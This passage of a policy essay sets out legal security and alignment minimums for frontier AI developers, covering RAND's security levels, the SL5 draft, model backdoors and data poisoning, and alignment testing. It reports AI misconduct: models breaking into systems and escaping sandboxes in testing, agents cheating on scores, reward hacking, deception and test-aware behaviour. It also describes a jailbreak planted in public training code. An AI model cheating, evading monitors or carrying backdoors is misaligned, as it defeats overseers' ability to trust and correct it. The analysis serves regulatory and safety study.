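Under the custom rule, Hexham and Norquay could lawfully cut their protection to a single day. Under the feasibility rule, all three are in breach but could comply by buying the same equipment the banks use, and a fair law would give them time to install it. Under the rule of scientific necessity, they could not comply for any amount of money, so the rule works as a ban until someone invents a better defence.

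The Clean Air Act's method gives a figure between custom and the leader's practice. It averages the scores of the five best developers, which are 100, 20, 1, 1 and 1 days, to get about 25 days. Norquay passes with 100 days, and Hexham narrowly fails with 20.

Suppose Hexham spends a year raising its defences to 100 days, while Norquay improves to 200. If the law requires companies to match the leader, the requirement doubles and Hexham is still in breach. If it requires the average of the best five, the requirement rises only to about 61 days, so Hexham now complies. The customary level stays the same because eight of the ten companies still hold out for one day. The feasible and necessary levels also stay the same, since they depend on the equipment for sale and the skill of intruders.

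All ten developers remain vulnerable to the most capable intruders. Yet none is at fault under the custom rule, and Norquay fully complies with a rule based on the leader. Both rules compare companies with one another, so they miss a danger that all the companies share. Hand's reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper* would at least apply to the bank equipment that the developers don't use.

### Prescriptive, outcome-based and risk-informed requirements

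A legislature has to choose the form of the duty as well as its level. Prescriptive requirements specify the measure a company must take, while outcome-based requirements specify only the result. These are the practice standards and performance standards described in the first section. Risk-informed requirements vary with the threat, so a model able to help with weapons needs stronger protection than a harmless one. Mitch and colleagues compared all three in their study of US security regimes.

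Prescriptive rules are clear, which makes them easier to follow and enforce. In an interview with Mitch and colleagues, a security manager made this point about the rules for contractors that hold classified information. Prescriptive rules work best where companies run similar systems, as in the payment card industry, whose standard specifies network controls and testing protocols in detail. Other interviewees found prescriptive rules too rigid, and one expert warned that organisations may meet the listed requirements and assume they are secure.

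Outcome-based rules allow for differences between sites. The lapsed regime for high-risk chemical plants set 18 performance standards, such as deterring theft, and let each site decide how to meet them. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university building that stores dangerous chemicals. Requiring a perimeter fence would make little sense on an open campus, where controlling access to the building would work better. The company can also choose the cheapest effective method and adopt new ones as they appear. In return, it must assess its own weaknesses and write a security plan, and an official must decide whether the plan is good enough. That judgement is subjective, and a regulator overseeing many companies will struggle to make it well.

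Risk-informed rules direct effort to where the threat is greatest, but they too depend on good self-assessment. Smaller health-care providers struggled to complete the risk assessments US law required because they lacked the expertise. A company also has an incentive to rate its own risks as low.

These drawbacks look smaller for frontier AI. The US health privacy rules cover more than a million organisations, whereas a frontier standard might cover a dozen, many with large security teams, so a regulator could read every plan closely. The developers also run similar enough equipment for some prescriptive rules to make sense. Mitch and colleagues propose a government-enforced AI standard that combines all three types. The EU Code pairs each security objective with a specific measure, but a developer may substitute another that achieves the same objective. The payment card standard allows similar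 substitutions.

### Is the duty too vague to enforce?

A company facing a fine for not using the "state of the art" may fairly object that it could not tell what the term required. The German Federal Constitutional Court rejected this objection to the Atomic Energy Act. It reasoned that in technical fields the alternative to some legal uncertainty is either an impractical rule or no rule, and that both protect people less. Legislators may therefore use open terms and leave agencies and courts to decide what they require.

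The ruling helps a frontier AI standard less than it first appears to. The reactor's operator needed a licence, so officials had to decide what was necessary before the reactor started. Under a minimum standard without a licence, the developer is worse off because it must guess what is necessary and may learn years later that a court disagrees. In the ruling, the court acknowledged that facts are harder to establish at the "state of the art" level, and Schmitz notes that judges may have to take sides in disputes between technicians.

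Dated guidance would remove much of this uncertainty. A regulator could publish a list of methods it accepts as state of the art on a given date, and agree not to penalise developers that used them properly until the next list took effect. The list need not be complete. Germany's cybersecurity authority, the BSI, says that nobody can describe the state of the art in general and conclusive terms, because the necessary measures differ from case to case. It lets operators of critical infrastructure, or their associations, write standards for their sectors and submit them for a suitability check. TeleTrusT's *State of the art*, a guideline from a German IT security association, rates individual measures by a published method and opens the results to public discussion.

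An industry that writes the first draft of its own standards brings expertise, but it may just write down what it already does. Schmitz warns that trade associations have an interest in getting their own best practice approved, and that it may fall short of the state of the art. This has happened in the United States, where a review cited by Mitch and colleagues found that the electricity industry's cybersecurity standards did not fully cover the practices recommended by a leading standards organisation.

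Developers can also reduce the vagueness by keeping records. The EU Code requires them to record why they relied on a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method. An inspector can then judge whether the company's reasons were sound when it made the choice, which is easier than judging whether the choice was the best in the world. No remedy makes the duty as clear as a speed limit, but most of the doubt concerns borderline companies, and Larkfield, with its one day, is not one of them.

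### Does it punish whoever reveals a better method?

If the law requires every company to match the best performer, Norquay's improvement to 200 days becomes binding on all of them, including Norquay. Norquay can then no longer drop the method if it proves too expensive or makes the model slow. It may therefore prefer to keep the improvement quiet or never develop it, and its rivals have even more reason to want that.

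Car makers have acted on this kind of reasoning. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The frontier AI industry is about as concentrated, and its members already meet to discuss safety practices.

But a leading company that has already paid for a safeguard gains if its rivals have to pay too, particularly if it can sell or license the method to them. It may therefore lobby to make its own product compulsory. Schmitz suggests that a tool may not count as "available" if its only vendor offers it to competitors on abusive terms. A standard for frontier developers should make this explicit.

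The objection is much weaker if new methods do not become binding automatically. The European Commission's chapter says that an alternative with equal or better results and greater efficiency deserves "consideration for wider adoption", which leaves room to test it first. Averaging companies' performance, as the Clean Air Act does, reduces the effect of any one company's improvement on the standard, and a transition period gives the others time to catch up. A standard based on what is feasible is also less vulnerable to the objection than one based on the leader's practice, because hiding a method does not help a company when equipment makers and academic researchers can demonstrate it independently.

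### Does it freeze practice once someone writes it down?

Guidance that makes a standard clear can also make it obsolete. The US government's neglected cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, mentioned earlier, is one example. A worse one is the EPA's limits on wastewater from steam-electric power plants, which the agency issued in 1982 and did not overhaul until 2015, even though the law called for the best available technology the whole time. The German court warned that "rigid rules would be regression at the expense of safety".

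An agency is less likely to let rules become outdated if the law sets a date for revising them. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter asked for regular reviews, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases and guidance from the EU's AI Office in between. They thought predictable dates would also help developers. Developers must also reassess their frameworks at least once a year after releasing a model. TeleTrusT revises its guideline regularly, and Euro Security's *TeleTrusT publishes updated guide ‘State of the Art in IT Security’* (2025) reports that the 2025 edition was a complete revision.

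Two years is a long time in AI, so the form of the rule matters as much as the timetable. If the law sets an objective and treats the listed measure as one way to meet it, a developer can replace an outdated measure without waiting for an amendment. The regulator still needs skilled staff to approve or reject the substitute. Missing the deadline for revising the guidance also needs a consequence. For instance, the law could stop developers from relying on old guidance as a defence once it expires, which would give them a reason to press for the revision.

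### A fixed floor beneath a moving standard

A legislature can combine a fixed floor, which applies whatever a developer's rivals do, with a duty to keep up with feasible improvements above it. In the example, the regulator might set the floor at 15 days. Larkfield and the seven developers like it would be in breach immediately, even though they are the majority. Guidance dated 1 January 2027 might then require 100 days by the middle of 2028. Norquay's move to 200 days would not change anyone's duty until the next revision, when the regulator would consider it along with the banks' equipment.

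The floor and the moving part of the duty suit different kinds of rules. Legislators can set the floor through prescriptive requirements and plain outcomes, because engineers already understand its precautions and penalties for missing it should come quickly. The moving part works better as an outcome scaled to risk. If a developer falls behind on that part, an order to improve makes more sense than a fine as a first response, since reasonable experts may disagree about what was feasible.

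Companies may treat a floor as a target. The moving duty is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the regulator enforces it. If legislators base the floor on current industry practice, it will be too low whenever the whole industry is careless. Under the EU Code, by contrast, every covered developer should at least plan to resist an attack by roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. Because this benchmark is defined partly by budget, the required defence rises without any redrafting as AI makes hacking cheaper and the same €1 million buys a stronger attack.

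Neither part covers the gap between the 250 days engineers can achieve and the 400 the researchers think are necessary. A duty of care cannot close this gap, because no developer could comply. The legislature has to decide whether to accept the remaining danger, as German law accepted a small residual risk from reactors, or to restrict the most dangerous models until better defences exist. The legislature may face that choice immediately for alignment, since it is unclear whether any existing method is good enough for the most capable models.

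## What a minimum cybersecurity standard would contain

A cybersecurity standard for frontier developers would have to protect the model weights, the training methods, the training process itself and the computers that run the finished model. The weights are the top priority because a thief who has them can skip nearly all the developer's work. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen copy, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per 750 words.

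An attacker can compromise a model's confidentiality by stealing it, its integrity by secretly altering it, or its availability by taking it offline. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) notes that companies lose revenue and customers during outages, so the market already rewards availability. A legal minimum can therefore concentrate on theft and tampering.

### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

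RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff from frontier developers. They identified 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring an attacker closer to a model's weights, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority against real systems. Fifteen are ordinary computer attacks, such as exploiting a software flaw, cracking a password or finding a poorly protected additional copy of the weights. Seven require physical access and range from planting a small device to a military takeover. Five target people, for example through bribery or extortion, and another five are specific to AI, such as training a copy on the model's answers. Three go through suppliers, and three more reach well-protected data or networks by means such as eavesdropping.

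Small oversights can be enough to let an attacker in. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, even though a fix had been available for more than two years. RAND also mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Strong encryption does little against a bribed administrator, so a regulator should not let a developer offset a failure in one area with a high score in another.

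### The five security levels

RAND defines each security level by the kind of attacker a system can probably stop, then lists the measures experts think are needed to do so. Every level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access logs, regular software updates |
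| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use, four layers |
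| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

The most capable states can carry out standard operations more than 100 times a year, but they give top priority to only a handful.

To sort the measures, RAND asked its experts to rate from 1 to 5 how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. It listed each defence at the lowest security level where the attack it blocks scored above 1. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for every attacker up to SL3 but higher for states, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook them.

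RAND expects these lists to need correction and calls them neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. AI agents have become capable of skilled hacking since the lists were published in 2024, so measures that would have stopped a criminal group then may not stop one now. A law should therefore define the required level of security by the kind of attacker a company must be able to stop, and treat RAND's measures as the usual way of meeting it.

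### What the SL5 standard adds

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's top security level into something engineers can build. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI have contributed. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft with 43 controls in ten families, covering areas including access, staff, suppliers and buildings. It is designed against an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

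The SL5 draft builds on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The catalogue leaves some details to each organisation. For instance, its dual authorisation control requires two people to approve certain actions but lets the organisation choose which ones. The draft tells developers to emphasise operations on their most sensitive models and on the encryption keys that protect them. Organisations that already use the catalogue would need to learn only the additions. NIST is developing its own additions for AI systems from the same controls, which would give a regulator an official text to work from.

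Under the draft, a developer would keep its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, "weight enclaves" would hold the weights and run only code that staff had tested and cryptographically signed. Hardware would limit how much data could leave an enclave per second, so a thief who got past every other defence would still need a very long time to copy the weights.

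Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, and the limit on outgoing data is one megabit per second. Copying the weights out would take 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 185 days. The same limit would allow roughly 31,000 tokens (word fragments) per second, at four bytes each, possibly enough for a few hundred research agents.

The method would fail for a large public service. A company sending its customers a trillion tokens a day through the same boundary would have to let out 4 terabytes a day, twice the size of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit works only if the model is much larger than its outputs. They focus mainly on a developer that uses AI to automate its own research. RAND says serving customers at SL5 will require more research and development.

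The 43 controls are only part of SL5. Thiergart and colleagues started with them because they take years to put in place. Sensitive equipment would have to go in enclosed rooms that meet construction rules for US intelligence facilities, with interlocking double doors and shielding against radio emissions. Chips would need their own security features, such as memory that the host computer cannot read, and manufacturers must include these before finalising the chip's design. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor for some of this protection.

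The task force wants developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, and such models would be a far more attractive target. A developer that waits until then to order the building and chips will not be ready in time.

Parts of the draft are not ready to become law. It would let a company's own security chief certify its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether that gives any real assurance. They also postponed measures specific to misaligned models, which they regard as a distinct kind of insider threat.

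### Training methods are harder to contain

Limits on outgoing data cannot stop the theft of an idea short enough to write in one sentence. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) examines how to protect the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such insights halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who stole two years of insights could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need.

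This knowledge is spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain it. The experts they consulted thought that even amateurs could exploit human weaknesses, such as an employee's tendency to say too much at a conference.

Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person and system only part of the knowledge. They define five levels of protection for insights, parallel to RAND's levels for weights. The first two are good practices that impose little burden. The third adds formal classification of data, insider-threat programmes and divided networks. The top two could involve isolated facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

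Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2. The law should probably also set a lower minimum for insights than for weights, because restrictions on what researchers may discuss slow down research every day, including research on safety. A thief who steals insights rather than weights also has to train a model before benefiting from them.

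### Hidden changes to a model

RAND's levels concern theft, but an attacker may instead want to change how a model behaves. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A subverted model might contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on harmful behaviour. In the most sophisticated case, the model would be secretly loyal to the attacker and scheme on their behalf without any trigger, though they judged that models were not yet capable enough for this. Banerjee and Aarne imagine spies planting a backdoor in a popular coding agent, which then adds subtle flaws to software at banks and government agencies.

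Poisoned text can arrive in public data, so a well-guarded data centre would not keep it out. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text let users bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If the number stays about the same for larger models, the malicious documents will make up a smaller share of the data as training sets grow, and will be harder to find.

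Banerjee and Aarne recommend securing the infrastructure, checking the training data, examining the finished model and monitoring it in use. They consider all these defences underdeveloped and propose voluntary federal guidance, not binding rules. A legal minimum could still require developers to record where their training data came from and to have two people approve each change to the training code. It could not yet require them to prove that a model has no backdoor, because nobody knows how.

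### How secure the leading companies are

Developers cannot responsibly publish every detail of their defences, since doing so would help attackers. Their public accounts are therefore incomplete, and they come from an interested party. Still, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) frankly attributes the break-ins by its models during testing partly to "a failure of operational security".

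Outside estimates describe the industry as a whole. Many of RAND's experts believed in 2024 that organisations had already adopted many of the listed measures, especially at the lower levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the basic protections for insights. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice does not reach SL5 and probably will not before AI can automate AI research. The task force exists to promote SL5, but RAND also considered that level out of reach in 2024. These estimates are consistent with companies being anywhere from SL2 to SL4. Two incidents in October 2026 provide more specific evidence.

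Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's defunct cost-cutting body, said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The agents exploited flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, according to Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report.

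Anthropic said the agents did not reach its source code, its model weights or users' conversations with Claude. It said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. Anthropic had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws, and it accused Cathedral of exaggerating what they meant for national security.

On 9 October federal authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials described this as an attempt to record sensitive conversations about the company's technology. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the allegations. Staff found the device around 30 September,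 about two days after someone had plugged it into the back of a television, but could not read its encrypted contents. Cameras had filmed the engineer on several dates near the room, which he was not authorised to enter. On 5 October security staff found a similar device in a bag with his wallet and identification.

Prosecutors have charged him with intercepting, or trying to intercept, conversations, not with stealing weights. His defence has asked the public to withhold judgment.

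The assurance about Anthropic's weights comes from Anthropic itself. Even if it is correct, Cathedral's agents reached meeting transcripts and chat messages, where staff may discuss training methods. The recorder at OpenAI was in a room where executives talk. The incidents involved a capable outside group and, if the allegations are true, an insider, and SL3 is meant to stop both. SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

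### A specimen minimum for one developer

Suppose a regulator requires Larkfield, the fictional developer from earlier sections, to reach SL3. Larkfield already meets SL2, but 90 of its staff can copy the weights. The requirements below adapt RAND's measures, and the evidence is what an inspector could reasonably request.

| Requirement at SL3 | Evidence for the inspector | What SL4 would add |
|---|---|---|
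| Keep the weights on a few dedicated machines and list every copy | The list, compared with storage records and a search of the network | Isolated storage, with a hardware limit on outgoing data |
| Let staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult | The software's code, and a copying attempt in the inspector's presence | Specialised hardware at every external connection |
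| Require two people to approve sensitive access, and remove access that nobody needs | The access list with a reason beside each name, and approvals for dates the inspector picks | Encryption of the weights even while the model runs |
| Log all access and investigate unusual activity | Original logs for a week the inspector picks, with notes on each alert | Hardware protection for the logs |
| Guard the data centre and search it for unauthorised devices | Visitor records, search reports and an unannounced visit | More guards, and no personal devices near the equipment |
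| Run an insider-threat programme | Training records and anonymised case files | Occasional tests of employees' integrity |
| Hold suppliers to the company's own level of security | An inventory of suppliers and outside software, with the result of each review | A strict list of the only software allowed to run |
| Pay an elite outside team to attack the system, including with an insider's access | The contract, the full report and proof of repairs | Testers who have dealt with intelligence agencies, and repeated attempts to steal the weights |
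| Maintain two independent layers of defence | Design documents, and a test with one layer switched off | Four independent layers |

Larkfield should also keep the integrity records described above, and an inspector could check them by tracing a sample of one model's training data back to its sources. To protect its insights, Larkfield could start by classifying its documents and limiting who can open the most sensitive ones. The supplier requirement is especially important after Cathedral's intrusion. Alex Stamos, security chief at the coding company Cognition, told reporters that connecting outside applications to company systems is already an enormous problem for everyone.

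Suppose an inspector asks Larkfield about 12 March, when one of its engineers fine-tuned the model. Before the new rules, she would have copied the weights to a research server. Instead, she submitted the job through the approved software, a colleague authorised it, and it ran where the weights are stored. The inspector finds the request, the approval and a log showing that 40 megabytes of results left the system. The weights take up 2 terabytes, so that transfer cannot have contained a copy of them. If the log showed an unapproved 2-terabyte transfer, Larkfield would be in breach even if nobody had stolen anything.

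At the most critical points, RAND's SL4 would not let Larkfield rely on software or general-purpose hardware for security, because states may know of flaws that nobody else has found. The weights would need confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the host computer's administrator cannot read it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw this as the next strategic step, but RAND judged in mid-2024 that it was not ready for full-scale use, and Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026.

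### Money, research speed and staff access

RAND found that cost and effort rise significantly with each level. Developers may worry more about delays to research than about the price of guards and equipment, because the delays may cost more. Larkfield spends $1.4 billion a year on research. The percentages here are invented, but if SL3 slowed that work by 2%, it would lose the equivalent of $28 million of research a year, and if SL4 slowed it by 15%, the loss would be $210 million.

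RAND's experts particularly disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a company cannot secure its weights without cutting that number drastically, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Good software can reduce the conflict by letting people run experiments on the weights without being able to copy them. Most of Larkfield's 90 people need to run experiments, but very few need to copy the weights. The experts also disagreed about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others expected them to fail and to seriously obstruct legitimate work.

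SL5 would heavily restrict daily research. Engineers could not write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave, and each enclave would have to stay in one building. Larger transfers between enclaves would require encrypted physical drives, which might make it impossible to train a model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues would still allow people and AI agents to try unreviewed code in confined areas outside the enclaves, so some experiments could continue.

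Staff would also give up some privacy. The draft would have people in sensitive roles report foreign contacts and, at higher levels, notify the company before travelling. Private companies cannot carry out the background checks that governments can. It is also unclear how much monitoring California and Illinois law would permit, or how to screen foreign nationals to an equivalent standard. A legislature that wanted SL5 would probably have to provide government help with vetting.

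SL3 looks like the most defensible legal minimum for now. RAND's experts disagreed about some of its details, but they disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5, mainly over the measures that would most harm productivity and workplace culture. A small developer might need extra time to reach SL3, but it would not need a lower level.

### Can any company resist a determined state?

Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND took a position between them. It thought that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, but that a company could plausibly resist most operations by such a state with isolated networks, new hardware and probably help from national security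 agencies.

Pessimists can point to breaches of US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. They can also point to the attackers' resources, since North Korea alone reportedly spends between $400 million and $800 million a year on cyber operations. The lack of known thefts by states is weak evidence for the optimists, because most advanced intruders go undetected for years. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most serious state attacks they knew of had never become public.

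Defences are worth having even if they don't stop every attack. Suppose a state makes ten independent attempts on Larkfield, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If better defences cut the chance per attempt to 2%, the overall chance falls to 18%. Attackers learn from failure, so the actual chance would be higher. But better defences may also reduce the number of attempts to one or two, if only a top-priority operation has any hope of working.

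The law should not punish a developer for an attack that no company could have stopped. It can require SL3 now, set a date for SL4 where theft would do the most damage, and penalise a company that has not begun planning the buildings and chips it would need for SL5.

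## What a minimum alignment standard would contain

RAND could divide security into levels because engineers can describe an attacker and then imitate one. A company can hire skilled hackers for a few months and see whether they reach the model's weights. Nobody has produced a comparable scale for alignment. No developer can list every limit a model should respect or every situation in which it might ignore one. A model, unlike a security control, may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test.

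A law could require developers to follow set procedures, keep the model's rate of specified misconduct below a maximum, or present a safety case, which is an argument that the model is safe enough. The usefulness of each requirement depends on what researchers can measure.

### Faults that researchers can measure

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to score models. It finds significant technical and conceptual shortcomings. Researchers have not agreed on any benchmark as a measure of overall alignment. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls for the urgent development of better measurement tools.

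Benchmarks work better for single faults. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could train ten faults out of small open-weight models. The faults included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed score instead of doing what the user wants). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent the result to a separate evaluator, which scored it on three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers hid one further benchmark from them altogether.

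For all ten faults, the top method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had contributed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues note that the comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise an idea after seeing a result and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

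Another experiment used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, brought the early version's score in an automated audit to 65%. The released version scored 72%.

A developer can therefore probably reduce a fault at modest cost if it has good benchmarks, and a standard can reasonably require developers to try. When the agents in the experiment worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, which suggests that a rule should use several and keep at least one secret. The rule should also prevent high scores on some benchmarks from hiding neglect of another, as the geometric mean used by Chen and colleagues does. If a method closes 90% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric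 mean is zero.

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by chance. A developer facing a legal threshold would be tempted to do the same, so a regulator should see every run.

People have already learned to measure these ten faults. Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare failures have no benchmark, and that harder ones may appear only in work lasting days. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Anthropic accepts that such audits are "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

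### How far experts agree about the rest

A duty to use state-of-the-art methods assumes that experts can recognise the better method, but in alignment research they often disagree. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals. They recruited ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score them. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

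Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, about what chance would produce. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49% across all the revised judgements. It reached 68% only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where a researcher reported strong confidence after discussion. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher saw a wide gap in quality, and agreement rose to an estimated 77%. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time.

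This is a small study, and predicting which research will succeed is harder than judging whether a company has followed good practice. But a regulator who asked a panel to name the best alignment methods could expect clear answers in the obvious cases and answers close to chance in many others. That is a good reason to keep disputed methods out of a legal minimum.

### Required procedures

A procedural rule specifies what a developer must do but not what result it must achieve. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a report that draws on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Under a procedural rule covering all three, Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, would submit its test plan and all the test transcripts, a description of its monitoring and the alerts it raised, and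 a report on how each incident was caused and fixed.

Anthropic's November 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how much a willing company can already do. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists its contents, which include cheating during training, behaviour in pilot use, honesty, escapes from a sandbox (the sealed environment where a model is tested), outside testing by AISI and an examination of the model's internal activity. A procedural rule would require every frontier developer to run tests like these. It could also require outside testing, so that no company could bypass a body such as AISI, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

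Larkfield could do all of this and still release a dangerous model. Its tests might last an hour, while the model misbehaves only on the third day of a project. Its monitors might also miss the misbehavior. Developers typically have one frontier model monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) describes the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood". *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that, in pre-release tests, many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

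Incident review has the clearest record of changing what people do. AISI used to allow internet access as standard in its hacking tests but, according to Anthropic, no longer does. Anthropic found its own models' break-ins only because it reviewed old records.

### A maximum rate of misconduct

A result-based rule might allow no more than one unauthorised attack on an outside system per million tasks. Larkfield would report how many tests it ran, how it chose them and how many the model failed.

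Suppose the model's true failure rate is p and the tests are independent. The model passes each test with probability 1 − p, so it passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and the bound is p ≈ 3/n. Larkfield therefore needs about three million tests with no failures to show a rate below one in a million.

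Existing tests are far smaller. Most of the sizes below come from *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026). The first row shows how many test runs AISI did on Mythos 5, which misbehaved in nine of them.

| Tests, if the model passed them all | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 43 (AISI's runs with Mythos 5) | About 7% | About 70,000 |
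| 400 (HarmBench) | 0.75% | 7,500 |
| 5,694 (AIR-Bench 2024) | 0.053% | About 530 |
| 11,435 (SafetyBench) | 0.026% | About 260 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so Larkfield would then need 4.7 million tests. If a model only just met the limit, Larkfield would usually be unable to prove it. At a true failure rate of one in a million, three million tests would produce three failures on average, with a 5% chance of none. For a 90% chance of no failures, the true rate would have to be about one in 28 million.

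The cost depends on how long the tasks are. Chen and colleagues paid roughly $4 an hour to run one of their agents. At that rate, three million one-hour tests would cost $12 million, which Larkfield could afford, but the same number of day-long tests would cost $288 million, nearly all its yearly revenue. Larkfield must also grade the transcripts. If its grading software wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand, staff will have 3,000 false alarms to check.

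The formula also holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. Suppose Larkfield reaches three million tests by running 300 scenarios 10,000 times each, and the model either always fails a given scenario or never does. Larkfield then has only 300 independent tests, so the bound is 1%.

The rule must also specify how hard testers try to provoke misconduct, because otherwise a developer could get a better score by running gentler tests. Suppose Larkfield's staff deliberately weaken the test environment, and the model breaks the rules in 3% of runs. That is 30 times a limit of one in 1,000, but the same model might have met the limit in gentler tests.

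A model that honestly passes can still be dangerous. At one failure per million tasks, a model that performs 50 million tasks a day would fail 50 times a day. The limit also covers only the kinds of misconduct that someone specified, and it counts minor and disastrous failures equally. *Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company calling the model its best-aligned yet and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model can do more damage when it does act badly, even if it rarely does. If Larkfield's old model fails ten times per million tasks and does $10,000 of damage each time, the expected damage is $100,000 per million tasks. If the new model fails only twice but does $1 million of damage each time, the expected damage is $2 million.

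Limits on failure rates are therefore useful against frequent misconduct. Showing that a failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes only 3,000 tests without a failure. Mythos 5 would have exceeded a limit at that level, but such a limit would do little to prevent a rare catastrophe.

### When the model suspects a test

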